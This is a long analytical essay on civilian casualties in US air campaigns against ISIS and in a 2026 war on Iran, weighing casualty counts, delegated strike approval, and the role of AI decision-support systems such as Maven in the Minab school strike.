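Airwars' estimate of civilian deaths is roughly six to nine times the coalition's total. The coalition had strike logs and video that Airwars could not see, while Airwars collected local news and social media posts that the coalition often distrusted. Airwars recorded local claims that the coalition killed between 19,233 and 29,841 civilians, but its main estimate includes only incidents for which it judged the reporting "fair" or the coalition confirmed the deaths.

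Military staff had some good reasons for caution. The first source for the Zerai deaths was ISIS's own news agency, the Zanjili report came from a single local source, and the Red Cross had not said whose aircraft bombed the house in Risala. Residents may not be able to tell a coalition bomb from an Iraqi one, and may describe a dead fighter as a civilian. Someone assessing reports from abroad may count the same death twice. These problems could make the Airwars range too high, though unreported incidents could make it too low.

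The coalition also did not count civilian deaths caused by its partners' strikes. If an Iraqi attack seemed to match a report of civilian deaths, the coalition sent the details to the Iraqis but did not follow up.

Investigators who visited the sites also found many more deaths than the coalition did, so distrust of remote sources cannot explain the whole gap. In Raqqa, the coalition accepted responsibility for killing 178 civilians and wounding 62. A group of organisations led by Amnesty International and Airwars estimated between 774 and 1,600 casualties, after three months of fieldwork and a study of satellite images and local reports.

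McNerney later described Airwars' procedures as "very rigorous" and the military's as "flawed by comparison" (Tritten, 2022, *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*). McNerney was comparing methods, so the remark does not show where in the Airwars range the true total lies.

The gap between the coalition's count and Airwars' count persisted after the main battles ended. In March 2022 the coalition announced its rulings on another 68 cases. It accepted ten, in which 18 civilians had died, and rejected 53 as not credible and five as duplicates. Airwars put the deaths in the same incidents at between 45 and 166, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022).

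### How undercounting makes fast approval look safe

According to CENTCOM, by August 2017 the coalition had found credible reports of civilian casualties in 0.33 per cent of its separate attacks. Commanders who believed that figure had little reason to approve strikes more slowly.

McNerney and colleagues found that planned strikes left much better records than other strikes. The casualty cell had the most trouble finding video and damage assessments for strikes made in self-defence, which were often urgent. The military therefore could not reliably compare fast strikes with slow ones, because it had not missed the same share of incidents in each.

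An invented example shows what this can do to a comparison:

| | Planned strikes | Urgent strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strikes that harm civilians | 50 | 100 |
| Share of those that assessors recognise | 40% | 20% |
| Official number | 20 | 20 |

In this example, urgent strikes are twice as dangerous as planned ones, but both look equally safe in the official figures. The real detection rates are unknown. The undercount also hid mistakes in planned strikes, as in Zerai, so a corrected count might not show that speed was to blame.

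Undercounting also prevents the military from correcting its casualty estimates. Planners had predicted no civilian casualties in Zerai, and the coalition officially recorded none for more than three years, although 16 civilians had died. An analyst comparing the prediction with the official record during that time would have marked the prediction as correct.

Planners learned little even from an accepted case if nobody established why civilians had died. Khan found that only about a quarter of the files contained any further review, recommendations or lessons. The forms had no boxes for the causes of a mistake, which made it hard to find patterns across cases.

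The military had done better in Afghanistan, where commanders generally required an investigation of each civilian casualty incident. Between 2009 and 2012, a series of reviews used these investigations and other reports to identify common causes. Commanders changed their tactics, and McNerney and colleagues credit this approach with reducing both the number and the rate of civilian casualties. But investigations were slow, and the units involved often never saw the results. Against ISIS, commanders relied mainly on the quicker credibility assessments, so they could process more reports but learned less about what had gone wrong.

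### The reforms of 2022 and 2023

In January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, who had headed Central Command when the air war against ISIS began, ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm and improve the military's response to it. According to InterAction's *Civil Society Guidance for the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022), he wanted a centre of excellence and standard ways to collect data on civilian harm and learn from it. The centre's tasks included creating reporting procedures, which had previously varied between commands.

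The resulting action plan contained more than a hundred measures to be introduced in four phases over the financial years 2022 to 2025, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict and the Stimson Center (2024). In December 2023 the Pentagon followed it with an instruction that made civilian harm mitigation and response a standing department-wide policy.

The main change to investigations was the move towards common procedures and shared records, which could make it easier to match a report to a strike, keep the video and compare causes across many cases. RAND had also recommended that the military use more outside information and give a range of possible casualties. A range would let the military record its doubt about a case like the one of 14 January 2017, instead of adding nothing to the count.

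## Whether faster and lower-level approval raised civilian deaths

Civilian deaths from coalition strikes rose steeply in 2017, just after Lieutenant General Townsend allowed advisers near the front to approve some strikes. The timing alone doesn't show that the new procedure caused the rise, because in the same year the coalition attacked two crowded cities, ISIS stopped people from leaving them, and the military got better at recording the dead. Nobody can observe how many people would have died if the coalition had fought the same battles under the old procedure, so any estimate of the new procedure's effect has to come from comparisons.

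### Totals and rates

Total deaths show how much civilians suffered. Deaths per strike are a better guide to whether approval became less careful, because a commander who triples the number of strikes may kill more people even if staff check each one better. Deaths per weapon are useful too, since one strike may involve a single bomb or a dozen. An invented campaign shows how the measures can diverge:

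| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 300 |
| Weapons | 200 | 900 |
| Civilian deaths | 20 | 45 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 20 | 15 |
| Deaths per 100 weapons | 10 | 5 |

Deaths more than double in the second month, although the average strike is a quarter less deadly and the average weapon half as deadly.

Rates can also mislead. If staff add a hundred strikes on empty roads, deaths per strike will fall even though strikes on houses are as dangerous as before.

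### The war against ISIS by period

Airwars (2019) estimated the deaths from coalition strikes in each period. The table gives the lower end of each estimate, which is the only figure Airwars published for the first two periods. The weapon totals come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coalition Air Strikes Up in Iraq, Syria* and the Los Angeles Times.

| Period | Approval | Bombing | Minimum deaths |
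|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Central Command decided on nearly all strikes that endangered civilians until late in the year | 3,227 weapons in November | 712 |
| 1 January to 17 October 2016 | Lieutenant General MacFarland and some officers below him could approve riskier strikes | 3,167 weapons in June | 989 |
| 2017 | Some advisers could approve strikes under the directive of 26 December 2016 | More than 7,000 weapons in January and February, and 11,573 strikes in the year | 4,205 |
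| 2018 | The Pentagon dropped the casualty cut-off value | 3,593 strikes | 821 |

The gap at the end of 2016 covers roughly the first ten weeks of the battle for Mosul. Airwars' *Five years of war and ISIS is defeated as a territorial entity* (2019) put deaths for all of 2016 at 82 per cent above the previous year, which would be about 1,300.

Heavy bombing began well before advisers received their new powers. The coalition released about 3,500 weapons a month in early 2017, only 8 per cent more than in November 2015. These totals may omit thousands of strikes by Army helicopters and drones, according to Air Force Times' *US and coalition airstrikes against ISIS spike* (2017).

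### More strikes, or deadlier ones

By August 2019 Airwars had counted 34,402 air and artillery strikes and between 8,106 and 12,980 likely deaths. Subtracting its figures for 2017 and 2018 gives a rough rate for the rest of the war.

| Period | Deaths per 100 strikes, low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 36 | 56 |
| 2018 | 23 | 48 |
| August 2014 to 2016, and 2019 to August | 16 | 25 |

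If strikes in 2017 had been only as deadly as those in the last row, they would have killed about 1,850 people instead of 4,205, using the low estimates. The number of strikes therefore explains less than half of that year's deaths. The calculation combines two sets of figures published about six months apart, but the ranking is the same with the low and high estimates.

Civilian deaths fell in 2018 mostly because there were fewer strikes. Had the number of deaths per strike stayed at its 2017 level, the total would still have fallen by more than two-thirds, to about 1,300.

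### Crowded cities and trapped civilians

Airwars attributed the peak mainly to the phase of the war, concluding that the battles for Mosul and Raqqa mattered more than the change of president. Its evidence was that the death toll for 2018, under Trump, was close to those for 2015 and 2016, under Obama. This argument is weaker as a defence of the approval rules, because it doesn't account for the number of strikes, which was far lower in 2018 than in the earlier years.

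Months when strikes rose and deaths fell are better evidence that location mattered. In September 2018 a new ground offensive began in eastern Syria and coalition strikes there tripled, yet Airwars recorded its lowest monthly death toll of the war. Many residents had apparently left for camps in the countryside. In December, strikes rose by 48 per cent from the previous month and deaths fell by 59 per cent, though Airwars warned that the fall might reflect a breakdown in local reporting. If the figures are right, deaths depended more on whether people were still living in the target area than on the number of strikes.

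The increase in 2016 is harder to interpret. Civilian deaths rose from 2.0 a day in 2015 to 3.4 a day in 2016 before the assault on Mosul. Fighting had moved into denser areas, but commanders had also gained permission to accept more expected casualties in some places, and either change could have caused the rise.

In Mosul, ISIS mined the escape routes, shot at people who tried to leave and shelled those who moved towards Iraqi forces. About 200,000 people had fled after three months, fewer than expected. CIVIC and InterAction also blame large bombs and artillery, including the Iraqis' improvised rockets. They found no comprehensive count that separated the deaths caused by ISIS, Iraqi forces and the coalition.

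Hurried approval can do more harm where people are crowded together. Suppose quicker checks cause staff to miss the people in two houses per 100 strikes instead of one. If the bomb kills everyone inside, the extra mistake kills five people in a house of five, but 50 in a house where 50 have gathered. A level of checking that worked tolerably in open country could therefore be far more dangerous in Mosul, even if staff made no more mistakes. Hal Brands, a former Pentagon adviser quoted in CSBA's *Pentagon Defends Targeting as Reports of Civilian Death Tolls Rise*, also blamed the rise in reported deaths on a combination of relaxed rules, urban fighting and a brutal enemy.

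### Better reporting

The coalition made its civilian casualty cell permanent in December 2016, the same month as Townsend's directive. A comparison of official deaths before and after that month therefore mixes a change in approval with a change in counting. The running totals suggest that the counting did improve:

| Date | Coalition's total | Airwars' minimum | Airwars' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
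| March 2017 | 220 | 2,700 | 12 |
| September 2017 | 735 | About 5,500 | 7 |
| February 2018 | 841 | 6,137 | 7 |
| August 2019 | 1,321 | 8,106 | 6 |

The figures for March 2017 come from the Los Angeles Times, those for September from CIVIC and InterAction, and those for February 2018 from Euronews (2018). Over the whole period, the coalition's total grew sixfold while Airwars' tripled, so much of the coalition's increase must have come from accepting a larger share of the cases, including some from earlier years.

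Better reporting cannot explain the whole peak, because the casualty cell was still working in 2018, when Airwars' estimate fell by 80 per cent. The coalition's and Airwars' counts are also not fully independent, since Airwars referred just under 90 per cent of the incidents the coalition assessed that year.

### The Pentagon's answer

In 2018 a study group at the National Defense University reviewed civilian casualties from US strikes in the Middle East and Africa between 2015 and 2017 for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to The Cipher Brief, it concluded that delegating target engagement authority had not been a major factor in the rise in civilian casualties during the war against ISIS. This is the most direct official answer to the question, but it is weakened by the review's first footnote, where, Just Security reported, the group wrote that it was not trying to explain why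 casualties had increased.

The group also found that the process for positive identification did not increase the risk to civilians, but two members disagreed. According to the summary of their dissent in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*, they argued that interviews with military staff were unlikely to reveal misidentified targets, because staff usually do not know when they have misidentified one. The same objection applies to the finding on delegation, because an officer who believes that every strike he approved was sound will not report that his new authority caused deaths.

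Army Times' *Pentagon review calls for changes to how US investigates* (2019) reported that the reviewers' first recommendation concerned the danger of working through partner forces with different priorities. Delegation could increase that danger by changing the evidence behind a strike. A brigadier general in Baghdad told the Los Angeles Times that a coalition official in the field could start a strike after observing the target directly, while a strike cell could start one after confirming the target with at least two kinds of intelligence from different sources. The official in the field might see a sniper more clearly but lack other sources' information about a family downstairs.

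### Planned and dynamic strikes

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planned strikes on government buildings seem to have killed few civilians, while hurried strikes on leaders killed dozens and missed every intended target. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint Staff paper by Larry Lewis for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, draws the same contrast. But it adds no independent evidence, because Lewis could find no Defense Department assessment of civilian casualties in the invasion and cited the Human Rights Watch investigation instead.

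Differences between the targets weaken these comparisons. Planners choose planned targets partly because they stay in one place and can be struck at a safe hour, while dynamic targets often appear in the middle of a battle. Strikes on dynamic targets would probably be more dangerous to civilians even with identical checks. In the war against ISIS, the military also kept poorer records of urgent strikes, which could hide some of the difference in civilian deaths.

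A fairer test would compare similar houses in the same district during the same few weeks. Eastern Mosul in late December 2016 and early January 2017 is a promising case because the directive took effect during the battle. Researchers would need the time of each request and decision, the approving officer's post, the evidence available and a reliable count of the dead. They would also have to allow for other changes that winter, especially advisers moving closer to the front.

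Only part of this information is public. Al Jazeera's *US military releases data on civilian harm in war on ISIL* reports that the US military gave Airwars coordinates for 341 confirmed incidents of civilian harm, but coordinates alone do not show who approved a strike or how quickly. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War (DoW), was building a data platform for its civilian harm programme that might have made it easier to compare harm by level and speed of approval in future wars. The DoW Inspector General (2026) found that officials had ended the platform's funding and that many of the programme's staff had been lost or reassigned, although the secretary had announced no decision on proposals to change the programme.

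### The battle for Raqqa

The fullest study of a single battle is RAND's *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* (2022), which the Pentagon commissioned. It draws on interviews with commanders, pilots, planners, aid workers and journalists, and on strike logs, after-action reports and casualty assessments. Responsibility is easier to establish in Raqqa than in Mosul, because US forces carried out 95 per cent of the air strikes and fired all the artillery, according to Agence France-Presse's *US could have done more to limit civilian toll in Raqqa battle* (2022).

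RAND identified conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence as the major causes of civilian casualties, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). Most strikes were dynamic. When snipers pinned down the Syrian Democratic Forces, the coalition's partners on the ground, planners often had only minutes to assess the target and look for civilians. Doug Irving writes in his account of the study for RAND that planners had few sources inside the city and relied on aerial surveillance, which could not detect people in basements. The Syrian fighters would often rather have a whole building destroyed than lose more men searching it for one sniper.

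More time would have helped only if planners could have used it to gather information. According to CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*, the coalition had few troops on the ground to do this, and it approved some strikes quickly as self-defence of its partners. Amnesty International's *I Won't Forget This Carnage* says that strikes usually relied on coordinates from the coalition's Syrian partners, and that some may have been wrong. In April 2017, wrong coordinates led the coalition to kill 18 of those partners' fighters.

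The RAND report also criticised decisions commanders made before the battle. The coalition surrounded the city, which made it harder for residents to escape, and did too little beforehand to weaken ISIS's positions with precision strikes. Fighters could then keep falling back into populated areas. Commanders had much longer to make these decisions than a strike cell had to decide whether to hit a sniper, so slower, higher-level decisions did not necessarily protect civilians.

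The study cannot show how many deaths fast approval caused. It covers one battle, does not compare it with a similar battle where approval was slower, and relies partly on incomplete records. Its evidence of poor intelligence is more convincing, because the interviews and the casualty files describe the same problem.

### Afghanistan, where the rules tightened

In Afghanistan, policy moved in the opposite direction after an incident at Bala Baluk, in the west of the country, caused many civilian casualties in May 2009. That summer General Stanley McChrystal, the new head of the NATO-led force, told troops to limit air strikes on houses. Commanders also encouraged "tactical patience", which meant waiting and watching when the situation allowed.

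Lewis drew on four years of Joint Staff analysis of civilian casualties. He found that the NATO-led force caused fewer of these casualties over time, and that the average number per air strike that harmed civilians also fell. The available data showed "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness" and no apparent increase in casualties among friendly troops.

Waiting longer before striking addressed the main cause of civilian harm in Afghanistan, which was misidentification. Someone who watches men digging beside a road for another ten minutes may see them plant a crop instead of a bomb. The Afghan experience is some of the best evidence that taking more time can save lives, provided that observers can see the relevant people.

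The paper does not isolate the effect of the air strike restrictions, because commanders changed training, tactics and the tracking of casualties in the same period. Reliable figures began only in 2009, so there is no good baseline from before the change. Directives in 2005, 2007 and 2008 had failed to reduce the number of serious incidents, which suggests written rules alone were not enough. Lewis had also helped develop some of the lessons he was assessing.

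Shortland's *Recounting the Dead* analysed civilian casualty incidents that the NATO-led force caused between 2010 and 2013. Casualties again fell overall, but the result differed between air power and ground operations, which supports looking at each separately. Because the study period starts after the restrictions began, it cannot compare casualties before and after them.

The Afghan changes concerned when and how troops used force more than the rank of the person who approved it, so they are better evidence about the effects of patience than about those of delegation.

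### When slow approval costs lives

If Townsend was right that a stalled front line also kills civilians, a review that delays the advance may cause more deaths than it prevents. Iraqi or Syrian troops waiting for an air strike may lose men, or use artillery that is less accurate than a guided bomb. A longer siege can also kill any civilians ISIS is holding without food or medical care. None of these deaths appears in the number of civilians killed per coalition strike.

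Amnesty International estimated that all sides together killed at least 5,800 civilians in the 141-day battle for west Mosul, an average of about 290 a week. If slower approval had prolonged the battle by a week at that rate, it would have had to save about 290 people to offset the additional deaths. The additional deaths might have been fewer, because fewer strikes would probably have killed fewer people each day, and Iraqi officials estimated only 3,000 to 4,000 deaths in Mosul.

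It is harder to tell whether slower approval would have lengthened the battle. For *The Air War Against the Islamic State*, RAND researchers drew on strike data and interviews with more than 50 people who took part in the campaign. They thought a more aggressive air war might have defeated ISIS slightly sooner but was unlikely to have changed the timeline much, because the campaign depended on what local ground forces could and would do. The US Air Force sponsored the study, which gives extra weight to a finding that more bombing would have achieved little. But the study covered the whole campaign, and an hour's delay could still be disastrous for a battalion facing truck bombs.

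The Afghan experience also weakens the claim that restraint necessarily leads to more deaths among friendly troops. It is inconclusive for Mosul, because troops capturing a city eventually have to advance under fire, whereas a patrol fired on from a farmhouse can often withdraw.

Townsend's account suggests that commanders can hold off striking particular buildings without stopping an advance. He told TIME that after the al-Jadida strike, his forces began looking for hostages and noticed signs they might have missed before, such as boarded windows and doors that ISIS had welded shut. They avoided striking those buildings and bypassed them until the people inside could escape.

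The case for fast approval is therefore strongest when allied troops are in immediate danger and cannot withdraw safely. There is only weak evidence that slower approval across the whole campaign would have killed more civilians than it saved.

### How much each cause mattered

There is strong evidence that the quality of intelligence had a major effect on civilian deaths. Planners in Raqqa could not see who was in the basements, and the general who approved the al-Jadida strike did not know about the families downstairs. In Afghanistan, misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties. Better information would probably have saved lives whether a colonel or a four-star general approved the strikes.

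There is strong evidence that a faster tempo raised total civilian deaths, and moderate evidence that it raised deaths per strike. The number of strikes explains much of the difference in deaths between 2017 and 2018. The Afghan results and the accounts from Raqqa also make it likely that faster decisions led to some avoidable mistakes. The number of these mistakes is unknown, and longer reviews would have helped little without new information.

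The evidence that delegation itself raised civilian deaths is weak. Deaths rose after both major changes in approval authority, but each change coincided with a move into denser areas. A small or moderate effect is plausible, especially where delegation removed a second source of information or allowed commanders to accept more expected deaths. The evidence does not show that the lower rank of approving officers caused most of the increase in 2017, though the Pentagon's review does not justify ruling it out as a cause.

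## What carries over to targets generated with AI

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets or actions for a human to approve. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms to spot vehicles and people in drone footage. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars analysis (Shabibi, 2026), recounts that Google was the programme's first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it.

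### What Maven did in Iran

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Two weeks later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's part in the war at a Palantir conference. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and drew up plans covering the direction of attack and the weapons.

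Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them. Maven uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

Press accounts differ on how much Claude contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Both may be describing the same work, because staff must develop and validate a point of interest before it becomes a target.

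A thousand targets is about as many as NATO attacked in all 78 days over Kosovo. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days. Brian Hudson, in a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, gives the best available total for the campaign, 13,500 US strikes, and says Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing the target to calculating the fuel, so the total does not show how many targets the software found.

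The savings in staff and time are large. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in Iraq in 2003, which had needed more than 2,000. The paper adds that in Iran, senior commanders reportedly received in minutes information that used to take hours or days. These figures measure speed and output, not how often the information was right.

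Maven speeds up finding targets, matching them with weapons and aircraft, and preparing the file a commander sees. Under US doctrine, a commander still decides whether to strike, and lawyers still review the target list. People also do much of the work of checking that a file still describes the place correctly.

Israel had already used software to generate targets on a large scale in Gaza. Two systems, Gospel and Lavender, recommended targets and searched databases of suspected fighters. "Once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy," one source told the magazine +972, in a report quoted by Fortune (2024). The magazine's sources also said that Israeli forces routinely used unguided bombs because the targets had low value, and that this killed more civilians. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to approve Lavender's targets were probably wrong. They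 attribute how Israel used the system to the level of confidence its commanders accepted. If they are right, people set the standard of evidence, as they had set casualty cut-off values in earlier wars, and the software let them apply it to far more targets.

### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 a.m. on the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports put the death toll at 165 or more, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put it at 175 or more. A United Nations mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An estimated 120 of the dead were children.

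The school was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US records still described its building as an Iranian naval facility. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The images used for the strike were seven years old, according to The New York Times.

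The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Pentagon had received warnings about old intelligence. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

The agencies' priorities may explain why this entry stayed wrong. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles, and had not treated Iran's navy as a top priority. President Trump then made the navy one of the war's main targets, and commanders suddenly needed reliable files on places whose records analysts had had little reason to update.

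Human reviewers had one more chance to catch the mistake. Albergotti reports that they would have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision check, which compares satellite images for changes. Newer images showed walls and a separate entrance that had not been there before. The check was the best way to find such changes, but the reviewers would have asked for it only if they already suspected one.

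Target vetting had the same weakness, because it was optional. The Decoder reports that US Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day's strikes would be unthinkable.

### What is official

Most of this account comes from journalists' sources, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the military was investigating and that "we never target civilians". An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and that a formal investigation would interview everyone involved, from those who planned the strike to those who carried it out.

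Four months after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame or released any findings, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An official told the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school site. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

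The UN mission went further than the leaked American findings and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued more narrowly that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum's *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) still assessed the strike's legality from evidence available outside the inquiry.

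### Fewer people to look for civilians

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked to reduce civilian harm. A programme that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin began in 2022 called for planners to map where civilians were and study the risks to them before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, reported that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general was more cautious, because Trump's defense secretary had announced no decision on proposals to change the programme. At Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, the civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

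Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. Some of them may have been defending their own work, and they were not speaking specifically about Minab. Ten people could not have studied a thousand targets closely in the last days before a war. But the compound had probably been on a target list for years, and the programme was meant to map things like the school inside it.

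More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had also lowered the rank needed to approve lethal force and widened the categories of target. The War Zone's *Rapid Strike On Smuggling Ship Off Africa Highlights Increased Authorities* describes one use of the wider powers, in which US Africa Command bombed a vessel smuggling arms to the militant group al-Shabaab because there was no time to send a boarding party. Researchers who want to measure Maven's effect on civilians in Iran will therefore have to separate it from the effects of delegation, looser rules and staff cuts. Delegation in Mosul was hard to assess for the same reason.

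### People, databases or AI

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts. They said the analysts missed small changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than a human analyst.

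Lawfare, a site on law and national security, also blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, as does Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to do the work.

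Other writers think AI made such failures harder to catch. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that these systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. An article in War on the Rocks describes one way this could happen. An officer who trusts a recommendation too much can still see the alternatives, but if software has already narrowed the list, the officer may not know there was a choice. The article blames institutions that value speed over deliberation more than it blames the software.

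According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg has since reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Both statements fit the explanation that the database entry was old. If Maven took the label "naval facility" from the target database, its recommendation was not new evidence that the label was right. An officer who saw both the entry and the recommendation might still have thought that two sources agreed.

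The evidence that people and databases caused the original error is strong, though unofficial. The entry was already wrong in 2019, and several reviews failed to correct it. There is less evidence that reliance on AI removed a check that would have caught it. To show that, investigators would need to find a check that staff used to make and then dropped or hurried because of Maven. The staff cuts and the number of targets make this plausible, but no published document identifies such a check.

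The military had software that could compare the images, which also complicates Albergotti's claim about what AI could have done. Either nobody used the software on the school, or it missed the change.

Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts also want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps that would pass anomalies to a person.

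### Early Maven use in Somalia

Minab is a single case. In an analysis for Airwars, Shabibi looked for a pattern in an earlier campaign in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. He compared the two years before its introduction with the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the version of his analysis published by The Intercept. The last row is calculated from the numbers of strikes and deaths.

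| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths, and deadlier strikes for the rest. Finding more targets was one of Maven's aims, so Maven may have contributed to the larger number of strikes. The first period had so few strikes that a change this small in the share of harmful strikes could easily be due to chance.

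Other changes could explain the rise. In one of his first directives, Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. US forces previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would harm no civilians. According to The Intercept, the administration loosened these rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and relied more on private contractors. Airwars reported that General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded US forces in Africa, said at the time that he would keep the near-certainty standard for civilians.

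The number of strikes had also begun to rise before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. Airwars' first period also includes most of a year under the new directive, so it does not isolate the effect of the old rules. Comparing the months between the directive and Maven's arrival with the months afterwards would be fairer, but would leave even fewer strikes to study.

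Official casualty figures are little help. In April 2018 US Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, the first civilian casualties it had confirmed in Somalia, as The Intercept (2019) reported.

The largest gap in the evidence is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It made an exception after a series of strikes in Iraq, when Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped find the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Shabibi had no list of AI-assisted strikes, so he could compare periods but not strikes made with and without Maven. His finding that there is no evidence AI reduced harm in Somalia is sound, but the data do not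 show that AI increased it either.

During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody established who was in it.

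### Cadets and mistaken advice

Human approval is a useful safeguard only if people will reject a wrong recommendation. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

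Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds, and in some rounds they could see only part of the aircraft. After they answered, they usually received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, which could be right or wrong. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

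The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often, in the easier rounds where participants could check the answer themselves, they gave up their own answer to follow wrong advice from the AI. The public did this in 9 per cent of trials. Cadets were less than half as likely to do so, Defense One (2026) reported. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them.

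The result is encouraging, though the researchers do not claim that training caused it. Cadets were much better at the task to begin with, identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who can identify the aircraft. The cadets also took part three years after the public, when AI tools were more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

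Participants made their own judgement before they saw the advice, which probably helped both groups. An officer using Maven may see the recommendation first. Participants also judged ten aircraft, with no lives at stake and no list of a thousand targets waiting. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate. Users of a system that is right 99 times in 100 could therefore be poorly prepared for the one time it is wrong.

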